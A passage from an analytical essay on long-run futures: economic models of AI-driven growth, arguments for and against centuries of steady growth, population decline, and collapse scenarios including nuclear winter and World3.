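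The pace of change across the economy depends largely on how close together industries start adopting a technology. Electric motors suited some industries long before others. A general AI model is available to every industry on the day of its release, so they could all start at about the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is implausible because each industry still needs its own products, and much of the knowledge in an organisation has never been written down.

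### Weak links

Even instant adoption might raise total output less than people expect. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and a shortage of one holds back the others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) quantified it using American data.

The model uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which earlier measured how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. Here it measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another across the economy. If σ = 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, 1/*Y* is the average of 1/*x* over all tasks, where *Y* is output and *x* is the amount of each task that gets done. Every *x* starts at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/*x* falls to zero for those tasks, and 1/*Y* falls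 to 1 − *s*. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 if AI takes over half the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

This ceiling assumes that the people whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else useful. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour, and the gain is 1/(1 − *s*)². The table also shows σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

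| Share of tasks AI makes free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

A displaced translator cannot start work as an electrician next month, but over twenty years young people train for different work. The "nobody moves" columns are therefore a better guide to the first few years, and the other columns are better for the decades after.

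When the tasks differ in importance, *s* is the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI takes over. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did all the work a person can do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. These figures assume that workers don't move from the tasks AI takes over to the remaining ones.

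The results are extremely sensitive to σ. One review of American studies found plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. If 90% of tasks are automated and no workers move between tasks, the gain is less than sevenfold at 0.45 and about five-million-fold at 0.87, where the model no longer gives a useful ceiling. The elasticity between capital and labour also differs from the elasticity between tasks, as Jones and Tonetti point out, and the second is harder to measure.

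The growth rate these gains imply depends on how long they take. A tenfold rise in output is 26% a year if it takes a decade and less than 5% a year if it takes fifty years. Weak links limit how much output can rise when a given set of tasks is automated, and that rise can happen only as fast as the stages of diffusion allow.

Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate the spread of automation. To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

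In one simulation, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year across private business. Growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

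In the model, growth explodes if a single measure of how strongly it feeds on itself exceeds 1. The slow simulation is close to that threshold, at 0.95. If machines responded about 6% more strongly to new ideas, that economy would eventually explode too. It would be hard to tell in advance, because the slow simulation follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines ever learn the last few tasks.

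Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can damage the whole chain, so a bad actor with a superhuman AI programmer could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory before most of the economy had benefited. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, though they would respond mainly by strengthening defences across society.

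### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use much of the same economics but reach a very different conclusion. They call growth explosive if world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur by the end of this century.

Their main argument starts from the fact that a richer economy can build more machines but, since birth rates fell, has not produced more workers. If AI can do nearly all the work, the economy can buy workers too. Doubling all the machines and AI workers then doubles output with no new technology, and having twice as many researchers also improves technology. For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research yields 0.32 of a doubling in productivity. Each doubling of inputs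 therefore gives about 1.3 doublings of output, which pays for more inputs, and growth accelerates. This would happen even if doubling the inputs with fixed technology gave only 0.7 of a doubling of output.

A second argument doesn't rely on new technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, building more of them would by itself make the economy grow by 30% a year. How cheap they must be depends on how much of its output the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an AI as productive as an average worker would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, if it needs as much computing power as a middling estimate for the human brain. To grow by 30% a year at that price, the economy would have to invest about 20% of its output, which is a normal share for a rich country.

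If the brain estimate were ten times higher, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices have recently halved about every two and a half years, and at that rate the tenfold difference would disappear in a little over eight years.

The cost of robots is harder to dismiss. The calculation covers computing and electricity, but AI would also need robots to replace labour in nearly every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu say that an industrial robot can cost about $100,000. If every $15,000 AI worker also needed one, the economy would have to invest 83% of its output, by the same formula. If one in five needed one, the figure would be 36%, which some East Asian countries have managed. A robot that works day and night could replace several people, and mass production would cut its price, so this problem looks more likely to delay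 explosive growth than to rule it out. But the outcome still depends on robotics as well as on AI that thinks well.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider partial automation. If 90% of tasks are automated, σ = 0.5 and all workers move to the remaining tasks, they get the hundredfold gain in the table above, but they regard this as their least robust argument. It assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour. If AI could supply only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, even complete automation would raise output only tenfold. Land and energy might also run short.

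They doubt that regulation would hold growth back for long, since the rewards for defying it would be huge. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers carried machines and blueprints abroad until the government gave up in the 1840s.

The most important assumption is that AI can replace labour in nearly every task. If it can, Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth, and they count Epoch AI's 2025 modelling among the work that finds such growth possible once AI automates both production and research. The dispute is therefore mostly about which tasks will be automated last, and when. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that may need people for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten or playing professional sport. Professional sport is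 a less convincing example of a weak link, because factories can double their output without more football matches but would struggle without electricians.

Forecasts of growth differ accordingly. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the gain at 0.7 points. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. That post also quotes 13% growth by 2040 for Jones's fastest case, while the March 2026 draft gives nearly 10%, so the model's figures are still changing.

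### What businesses reported in 2026

The best regular measure of AI adoption in the United States is a nationally representative survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

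Older figures are not comparable because the survey used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only for its accounts could therefore start to count as an adopter without changing how it used AI. Even under the old wording, adoption rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

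Counting firms also gives a small shop the same weight as a multinational. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a special supplement to the same survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In a different survey, of individuals, about 41% said they used generative AI for work, presumably including some whose firms would say they don't use AI.

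None of these figures measures how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a gain of about 25% per hour of use. Use has surely grown since, but at the same gain per hour, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

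Even heavy use of AI may do little to increase output of the finished product if it is concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose coding is a third of the work behind a software release, and AI triples the amount of code while the rest of the work goes no faster. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a company would produce only about 29% more releases, and it would gain less if customers had little use for the extra software.

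The economy had not visibly changed pace by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that in May the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market, partly because economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Average growth is evidence against Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, in which the economy grows at 4.2% from the start. It is little evidence for or against Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, because they predict no explosion until AI can replace workers in nearly every task.

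## Steady growth for centuries

World output has grown by a few per cent a year within living memory, and most plans for pensions, public debt and the climate assume it will continue to. Whether growth can be steady for centuries depends partly on what "steady" means.

Technology could stay at a constant level, output could grow by the same percentage every year, or growth could accelerate steadily, with the growth rate rising by the same amount every year. Suppose output is now growing at 2% a year. If growth stops immediately, output in 300 years will be the same as today. If growth continues at 2%, output will be 380 times as large. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point a century, output will be about 30,000 times as large.

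Each kind of steadiness describes part of the past. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about 1700 nearly everyone expected the material conditions of life never to change. Income per person in the richest economies has grown roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. But over the last 10,000 years, growth has sped up enormously.

### What 2% a year adds up to

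In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops a calculation he found on Hanson's blog. At 2% growth a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and nobody could reach another large galaxy in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

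Energy runs short much sooner. Karnofsky cites a similar calculation in which energy use grows 2.3% a year and matches the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Growth on Earth would reach a limit even sooner, because people now use about 20 terawatts and the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would equal that sunlight in about 380 years, and the waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable before then. For steady growth to last even four centuries, output would have to grow much faster than energy use, or much of industry would have to leave the planet.

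Some readers objected that value need not depend on matter, since people can always invent better experiences. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He imagined a second worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, a year made up entirely of such seconds, and a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. At 2% growth, the economy would reach this total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be some 20 billion times larger. He admitted that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg went further in a paper, arguing that physics limits value as well as matter. In a comment under *This Can't Go On*, one of them suggested that the limits of brain emulation imply a fairly pessimistic bound on exponential growth beyond 10,000 years.

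The calculation assumes that people value each year's output 2% more than the previous year's. Official statistics compare one year's goods with the next year's at current prices and chain the results together, so the index could keep rising even after it was no longer clear what being 10^70 times richer meant.

Another common reaction, which Karnofsky takes up in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, is that we needn't worry yet about a limit thousands of years away. This is a fair complaint, because if 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it would end in this one would be only 1.2%. The argument from the number of atoms also doesn't show how growth would end. It could accelerate until it reached physical limits, fade gradually, or stop in a disaster. Karnofsky considers a gradual fade less likely than the alternatives because growth has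 accelerated in the past, but that argument depends on which curve fits the past.

### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known curve has a date attached. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American expert in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They argued that crowding makes animals compete but lets people cooperate, so a larger human population gets better at feeding and protecting itself and grows faster. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years, where *t* is the year:

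population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which is the *p* = 2 case of the growth equation given earlier. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining until that date.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
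|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula, if anything, underestimated the population. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it began to fall behind around 1993. The actual and predicted populations were so close at the time that either source could be right.

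Growth had stopped keeping up with the formula long before. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, to 2.7% a year by 1990 and 14% by 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% and then fell. Population stayed ahead of the curve for so long only because it had been growing faster than the formula required. Anyone tracking the growth rate could have seen the break in the 1970s, some fifteen years before it showed in the totals.

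Von Foerster was right that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, as *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) points out. But parents who could have supported more children chose to have fewer, and SciTechDaily puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. So although technology could still support a larger population, the population no longer grew faster as it became richer.

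Von Foerster and his colleagues had also recommended halving the birth rate. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and calls it tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. If so, his warning also applies to people who extend today's 2% growth for centuries.

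### Other curves through the same past

Robin Hanson modeled economic history as periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. Since industry took over, it has doubled roughly every 15 years. The two transitions sped up growth about 250-fold and 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

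Hanson also found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next began. That is eight or nine doublings. At 15 years each, they take little more than a century, so the industrial era could already be near its end. He said the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era, which seems right, since two transitions are very few to generalise from.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating process to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, so a plague or a burst of invention can push the economy off its path for a long time. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Karnofsky interprets the infinity as the fastest growth possible before some limit intervenes. Roodman was more interested in the instability than in the date. When he allowed the economy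 to use up natural resources, a similar model could produce a collapse instead.

Recent decades fit Roodman's curve poorly. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by roughly 3% a year since, though the curve implies that growth should have sped up. A long random shock could explain the shortfall, but in 1975 such a shock could also have explained the shortfall in population growth, which never recovered.

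In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, concluded that most figures for the ancient world are little better than guesses. Growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found very little evidence that it had accelerated steadily over the thousands of years before.

The ranges of published estimates support him. Estimates of the world's population run from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. Average growth between those dates could have been from 0.03% to 0.06% a year, and acceleration is hard to detect when the rate is uncertain by a factor of two. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, well below the published range.

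Yakovenko's newer fit, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also points to a break. In this fit, population at first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,100 years, and followed a hyperbola only from around 1700. The extrapolated hyperbola reaches a singularity in 2030, but it cannot describe the last few decades. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also puts the break near 1700, but argues that it began a spiral of growth that leads to a terminal phase of human existence. This date assumes that history had to pass exactly six unlikely steps, so it adds little independent support.

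On Roodman's curve, acceleration is normal and the last fifty years are an exception. If the growth rate instead changes in rare jumps, as Hanson and Garfinkel suggest, it can stay roughly constant for a long time between them, and we can learn almost nothing from the past about when the next jump will come. Garfinkel's view seems better supported, because it does not depend on figures for the Stone Age. It weakens the historical case for an explosion, but not the arguments based on what AI can do.

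### Whether technology could stand still

Bostrom finds a plateau at about today's level implausible, because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition during the period of fastest change in recorded history. He calculated around 2007 that if growth continued at the rate of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. That would require growth of about 4.5% a year. Even at 3%, which is closer to the actual rate since then, the world would be about 16 times richer by 2100.

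A plateau could also come later, after technology has advanced well beyond today's level but before it fundamentally changes human life. Bostrom thinks that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, a plateau would last only if something ended research or made it fruitless, and he examines three possible causes.

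Physical law is the weakest of them, since he sees nothing in it that rules out much more advanced technology. Difficulty is more promising, but a long series of hard steps would only delay progress. Progress would stop for good only if the next advance depended on enormously complex systems that fail if any part is wrong, and that nobody could build by trial and error or test piece by piece. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms can make complex systems more accident-prone by adding complexity, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software had run into such a barrier. But these barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. AI developers have since found a way round Lanier's barrier by training systems with billions of adjustable numbers through repeated small corrections. This is a kind of trial and error, and nobody has to design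 the parts.

People might also decide to stop. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years, and even a small chance of a breakout each year would add up over that time. Bostrom also points out that if governments enforced the decision with mind control or total surveillance, those methods might change human life so deeply that the result would no longer count as a plateau.

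The best candidate may be a gradual loss of interest, which he does not discuss under this heading. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress undermines itself, because prosperity removes the insecurity that drives people to strive and science runs out of large questions it can still answer. He thought his field was already close to that point, and he took Polynesia, where he believed plenty had made ambition unnecessary, as a model of the future. He was wrong about the timing, since gene editing and the sequencing of the human genome were still to come.

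Vinge based his own Golden Age on Stent's. In it, population falls peacefully until everyone can enjoy a high standard of living, then population and technology both rise again slowly over tens of thousands of years. Longer lives are important to Vinge's scenario because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to plan that far ahead, and would later remember what earlier generations had tried. A civilisation this patient could experiment gently with its population size and lifespan. Vinge still expects the species to become something greater eventually, so his Golden Age is closer to very slow growth than to stagnation. He thinks repeated disasters are much more plausible than this scenario.

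Stent's mechanism has the same weakness as a decision to stop. Most people could lose interest in progress without ending it, as long as a few ambitious groups kept going and gained wealth or power from the results. The mechanism would work better if progress needed many people.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The economist Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of AI research described earlier, thinks that progress does need many people. In his model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), new ideas come from researchers. If the population keeps shrinking, it eventually produces so few ideas that incomes level off while the people gradually disappear. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

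The effect can be strong. Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year and the number of researchers starts to fall by 0.5% a year. Using *A* for technology, with a starting level of 1, and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the highest level that *A* ever reaches is

*A* = (1 + β × 0.01/0.005)^(1/β)

With β = 1, technology eventually triples and then stops improving. With β = 3, close to the estimate for the American economy that Erdil and Besiroglu use, technology never doubles, and growth falls below 0.2% a year within a century. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, technology would level off at about 7.4 times its starting level.

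Such a decline is not imminent. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports United Nations projections that population will peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall by less than 0.1% a year to about 10.2 billion by 2100. But if women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, roughly the recent American figure, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, and population would shrink by almost 1% a year.

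Countries can also put more of their people into research, and many talented people still never get the chance to do it. This could keep growth going for decades after population peaks, but not for centuries, because the number of researchers can't exceed the population. Jones's case for levelling off is the most persuasive, since it needs only a trend already visible in dozens of countries. That trend could end steady growth thousands of years before the atoms in Karnofsky's argument run out. The argument's weak point is its assumption that birth rates stay low. If a minority had large families and its children did the same, it would make up a growing share of the population and could eventually reverse the decline.

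### AI in place of the missing people

The researchers in Jones's model need not be human. With β = 3, research effort must grow by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year. If AI can do everything that researchers do, companies could easily supply this growth, because their computing power is growing many times faster.

But the growth would then probably not be steady. When the human research workforce grows at a constant rate, technology also settles into a constant rate of growth, whatever the value of β. An economy that builds its researchers from its own output has no such outside growth rate to steady it. Its growth is constant only if *p* in the general growth equation is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Von Foerster's formula failed when greater wealth stopped leading to more people, but with AI, greater wealth would again lead to more researchers.

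If research always needs some people, the outcome depends on how well AI can substitute for them. Suppose that people and AI have equal weight and that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. If the number of human researchers falls by 0.5% a year, AI research labour must grow by 6.5% a year to keep growth constant, which looks feasible for a long time. With σ = 0.5, human researchers become a weak link, and the shrinking population limits growth again. AI can then at most double research effort, after which effort shrinks along with the population.

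## Collapse and extinction

A shrinking population would slow growth over centuries, but a disaster could stop it much sooner. Broderick's catalogue includes both a sudden catastrophe and a slower decline from pollution and scarcity, in which "things go to hell". Such a future could prevent a Spike or only delay it, depending on who survives and what they can rebuild.

| Future | What happens | Effect on a Spike |
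|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everybody dies | Prevents it, unless self-improving machines did the killing |
| One collapse, then recovery | Civilisation loses most of its people and technology, then rebuilds | Delays it for as long as rebuilding takes |
| Repeated collapse | Civilisation rises and falls again and again | Delays it until a civilisation escapes the cycle; prevents it if everyone dies first |
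| Slow decline | The economy shrinks over decades | Delays it if the economy recovers; prevents it otherwise |

A disaster can prevent a Spike only if it comes first. If the chance of a disaster that destroys civilisation is 0.2% a year, the chance that one happens before superhuman AI arrives is 2% if the AI is ten years away and 45% if it is 300 years away.

### Return to MADness

In Vinge's Return to MADness scenario, a revived nuclear standoff ends in a "bad afternoon", in which population plunges while technology is still near its height. Vinge thought that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget a larger danger. Between 1970 and 1990, he said, tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any political decision to start a war. He thought it very plausible that this danger would return, and that environmental stress could make it worse.

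He was sceptical of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and freeze the whole Earth, but admitted that nobody knew what the largest possible war would do. He worried more about the planners, because deterrence keeps raising the damage each side will accept, so very clever people keep working on ways to inflict more.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, put the world's nuclear arsenal at about 12,500 warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. They also report estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

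Most of these people would starve. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. The table shows three of the cases behind the estimates.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
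| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model covers the 6.7 billion people of 2010 and assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals. Even in the worst case, about a billion people survive, roughly as many as were alive in the early nineteenth century. If the estimates are right, this would be a collapse rather than an extinction.

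### The dispute over soot

Other modellers think far fewer people would starve. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and less spread. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed far larger exchanges than today's stockpiles allow, and that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, such a war would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot, less than half the worst case above but more than the case in which 2.5 billion people go without food.

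The proportion may not hold, because nobody knows how a modern city burns after the blast has turned much of it to rubble. According to the National Academies, the greatest uncertainties are the fires and how people would respond. In the 47-million-tonne case, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly across the world, wasted none and ate all the grain that now goes to animals. So even if the climate model is exactly right, anywhere from almost no one to 2.5 billion people could starve. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. That would make sharing food much harder.

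Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. If the first group is right, a country that struck first could starve its own people even if nobody struck back. This helps explain why the groups distrust each other, but it doesn't show how high the smoke would rise. Both groups largely agree that the Earth would cool substantially if enough soot reached the stratosphere.

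New simulations do not necessarily resolve the dispute over how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a simulation of a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, and the disruption lasts about six years. But the simulation starts with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it assumes the disputed amount.

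Measurements of smoke from burning buildings would help more, but none exist, according to the abstract of *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. The abstract adds that no American agency has begun the research that the National Academies recommended. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) says the panel's work was still under way in November. Vinge's doubts remain reasonable, though hundreds of millions of people could die from the explosions alone.

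### The Wheel of Time

Vinge found the Wheel of Time, his cycle of disaster and recovery, more plausible than the Golden Age because the Earth is unstable, human technology can do terrible damage, and even the best planning eventually fails. The Golden Age requires people to avoid every such disaster for tens of thousands of years. To have an even chance of lasting 20,000 years, it would need the risk of disaster to stay below about 1 in 29,000 a year.

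Vinge admitted that we know almost nothing about how far civilisation would fall each time or how long it would take to recover, because we have only one history to learn from. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, which would also be separate experiments. If they exchanged their histories by radio, each could learn from the others' disasters.

Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and recovery could continue forever, because it would require a very unusual cause, one that destroys every advanced civilisation, including those that know what destroyed the last one, but never kills everyone. If some civilisations could avoid collapse, one eventually would, and the cycle would end.

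Suppose each cycle has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and a 10% chance that civilisation develops technology advanced enough to end the collapses. The chance that the cycles continue is 80% each time, so the chance that they continue beyond 20 cycles is 0.8^20, or about 1%. On average, there are five cycles. Half of these histories end in extinction, and the other half reach the advanced technology.

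The result depends heavily on the assumption that the chances stay constant. In every row below, the first cycle has a 20% chance of being the last.

| Chance that a later cycle is the last | Still cycling after 20 cycles | Cycling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 15% | 12% |
| Halves each time | 65% | 65% |
| 20% divided by the number of the cycle | 47% | 0% |

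In the last row, the cycles must end eventually, but about 22% of histories would still be cycling after a thousand cycles. Bostrom therefore adds the condition that the chance of leaving the cycle must not shrink to zero too quickly.

The chance of leaving the cycle of collapse and recovery could shrink if each civilisation used up some of the fuel and ore that the next one needed. A poorer civilisation would be less likely to break out, and also less likely to build weapons that could kill everyone. But if survivors kept their predecessors' books, later civilisations could progress faster and the chance of leaving would rise. Natural disasters keep the chance of extinction above zero in any case, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

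We also don't know the chance per cycle. If it is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, about 41% of histories are still cycling after 20 rounds, although the average chance is over 10%. Bostrom's argument is therefore convincing over millions of years, but less so over the tens of thousands that interested Vinge.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) uses "crunch" for a future in which people survive but never reach a much more advanced condition. After a collapse, survivors might be unable to rebuild because today's civilisation has already used the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. They might also inherit a great deal of knowledge, which would make rebuilding easier. Bostrom considers a crunch much less likely than a "bang", his word for sudden extinction.

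Coal is probably the smallest problem for a society trying to industrialize again after a collapse. By 1900, when several countries were already industrial, the world had burned no more than about 20 billion tonnes. Known reserves today are about a trillion tonnes, some of it in thick seams close to the surface. Metal might even be easier to get, since ruined cities would contain a lot of refined steel and copper. Oil would be harder to get, because most of what remains requires deep wells or elaborate processing. A second industrial revolution might therefore depend on coal, wood and water power for longer than the first did.

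The knowledge needed for recovery could be more fragile. Paper books can last for centuries, but hard disks usually fail within decades, and much practical skill exists only in people's heads. Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* gives archaeologists and people who salvage old software a central role in recovery.

History gives limited evidence about recovery from a worldwide collapse because, as Bostrom notes, every past collapse has been local, so advanced societies elsewhere could carry on. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but institutions and technology survived, and the population recovered in about two centuries. After the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BCE, the Greeks lost writing for some four hundred years. They regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose own society had survived. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would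 have no intact society to learn from.

If 99% of people died, the survivors would need about 460 years to regain the old population at 1% growth a year. At 0.1%, which is still faster than ancient populations grew on average, they would need about 4,600 years. A rebuilding civilisation wouldn't need eight billion people before it could make computers, so the delay to a Spike could be shorter, but it would probably still last centuries.

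### When things go to hell slowly

The best-known model of slow decline is World3, a computer model presented in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows and three colleagues wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. World3 links population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. As the resources that are easiest to extract run out, industry has to spend more to get the rest, which leaves less for new machines.

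Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. It consumes 60, uses 20 to replace worn-out machines and uses 5 to obtain resources. The remaining 15 go into growth. If obtaining resources comes to take 20 units, growth stops, and if it takes more, the economy can no longer replace all its machines. Farming then suffers because it depends on industry for fertiliser and equipment. In the model's standard run, industrial output and food per person start to fall early in the twenty-first century, and population starts to fall some decades later.

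Bostrom writes that the book predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. This is unfair to the standard run, in which growth continues past 2000. Some of Paul Ehrlich's forecasts in *The Population Bomb* (1968) did fail in this way.

Later comparisons seem at first to support the model. In 2008, the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data matched the standard run well. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two fitted best. One starts with twice the resources and collapses from pollution instead, while the other assumes very rapid technological progress and has only a moderate decline.

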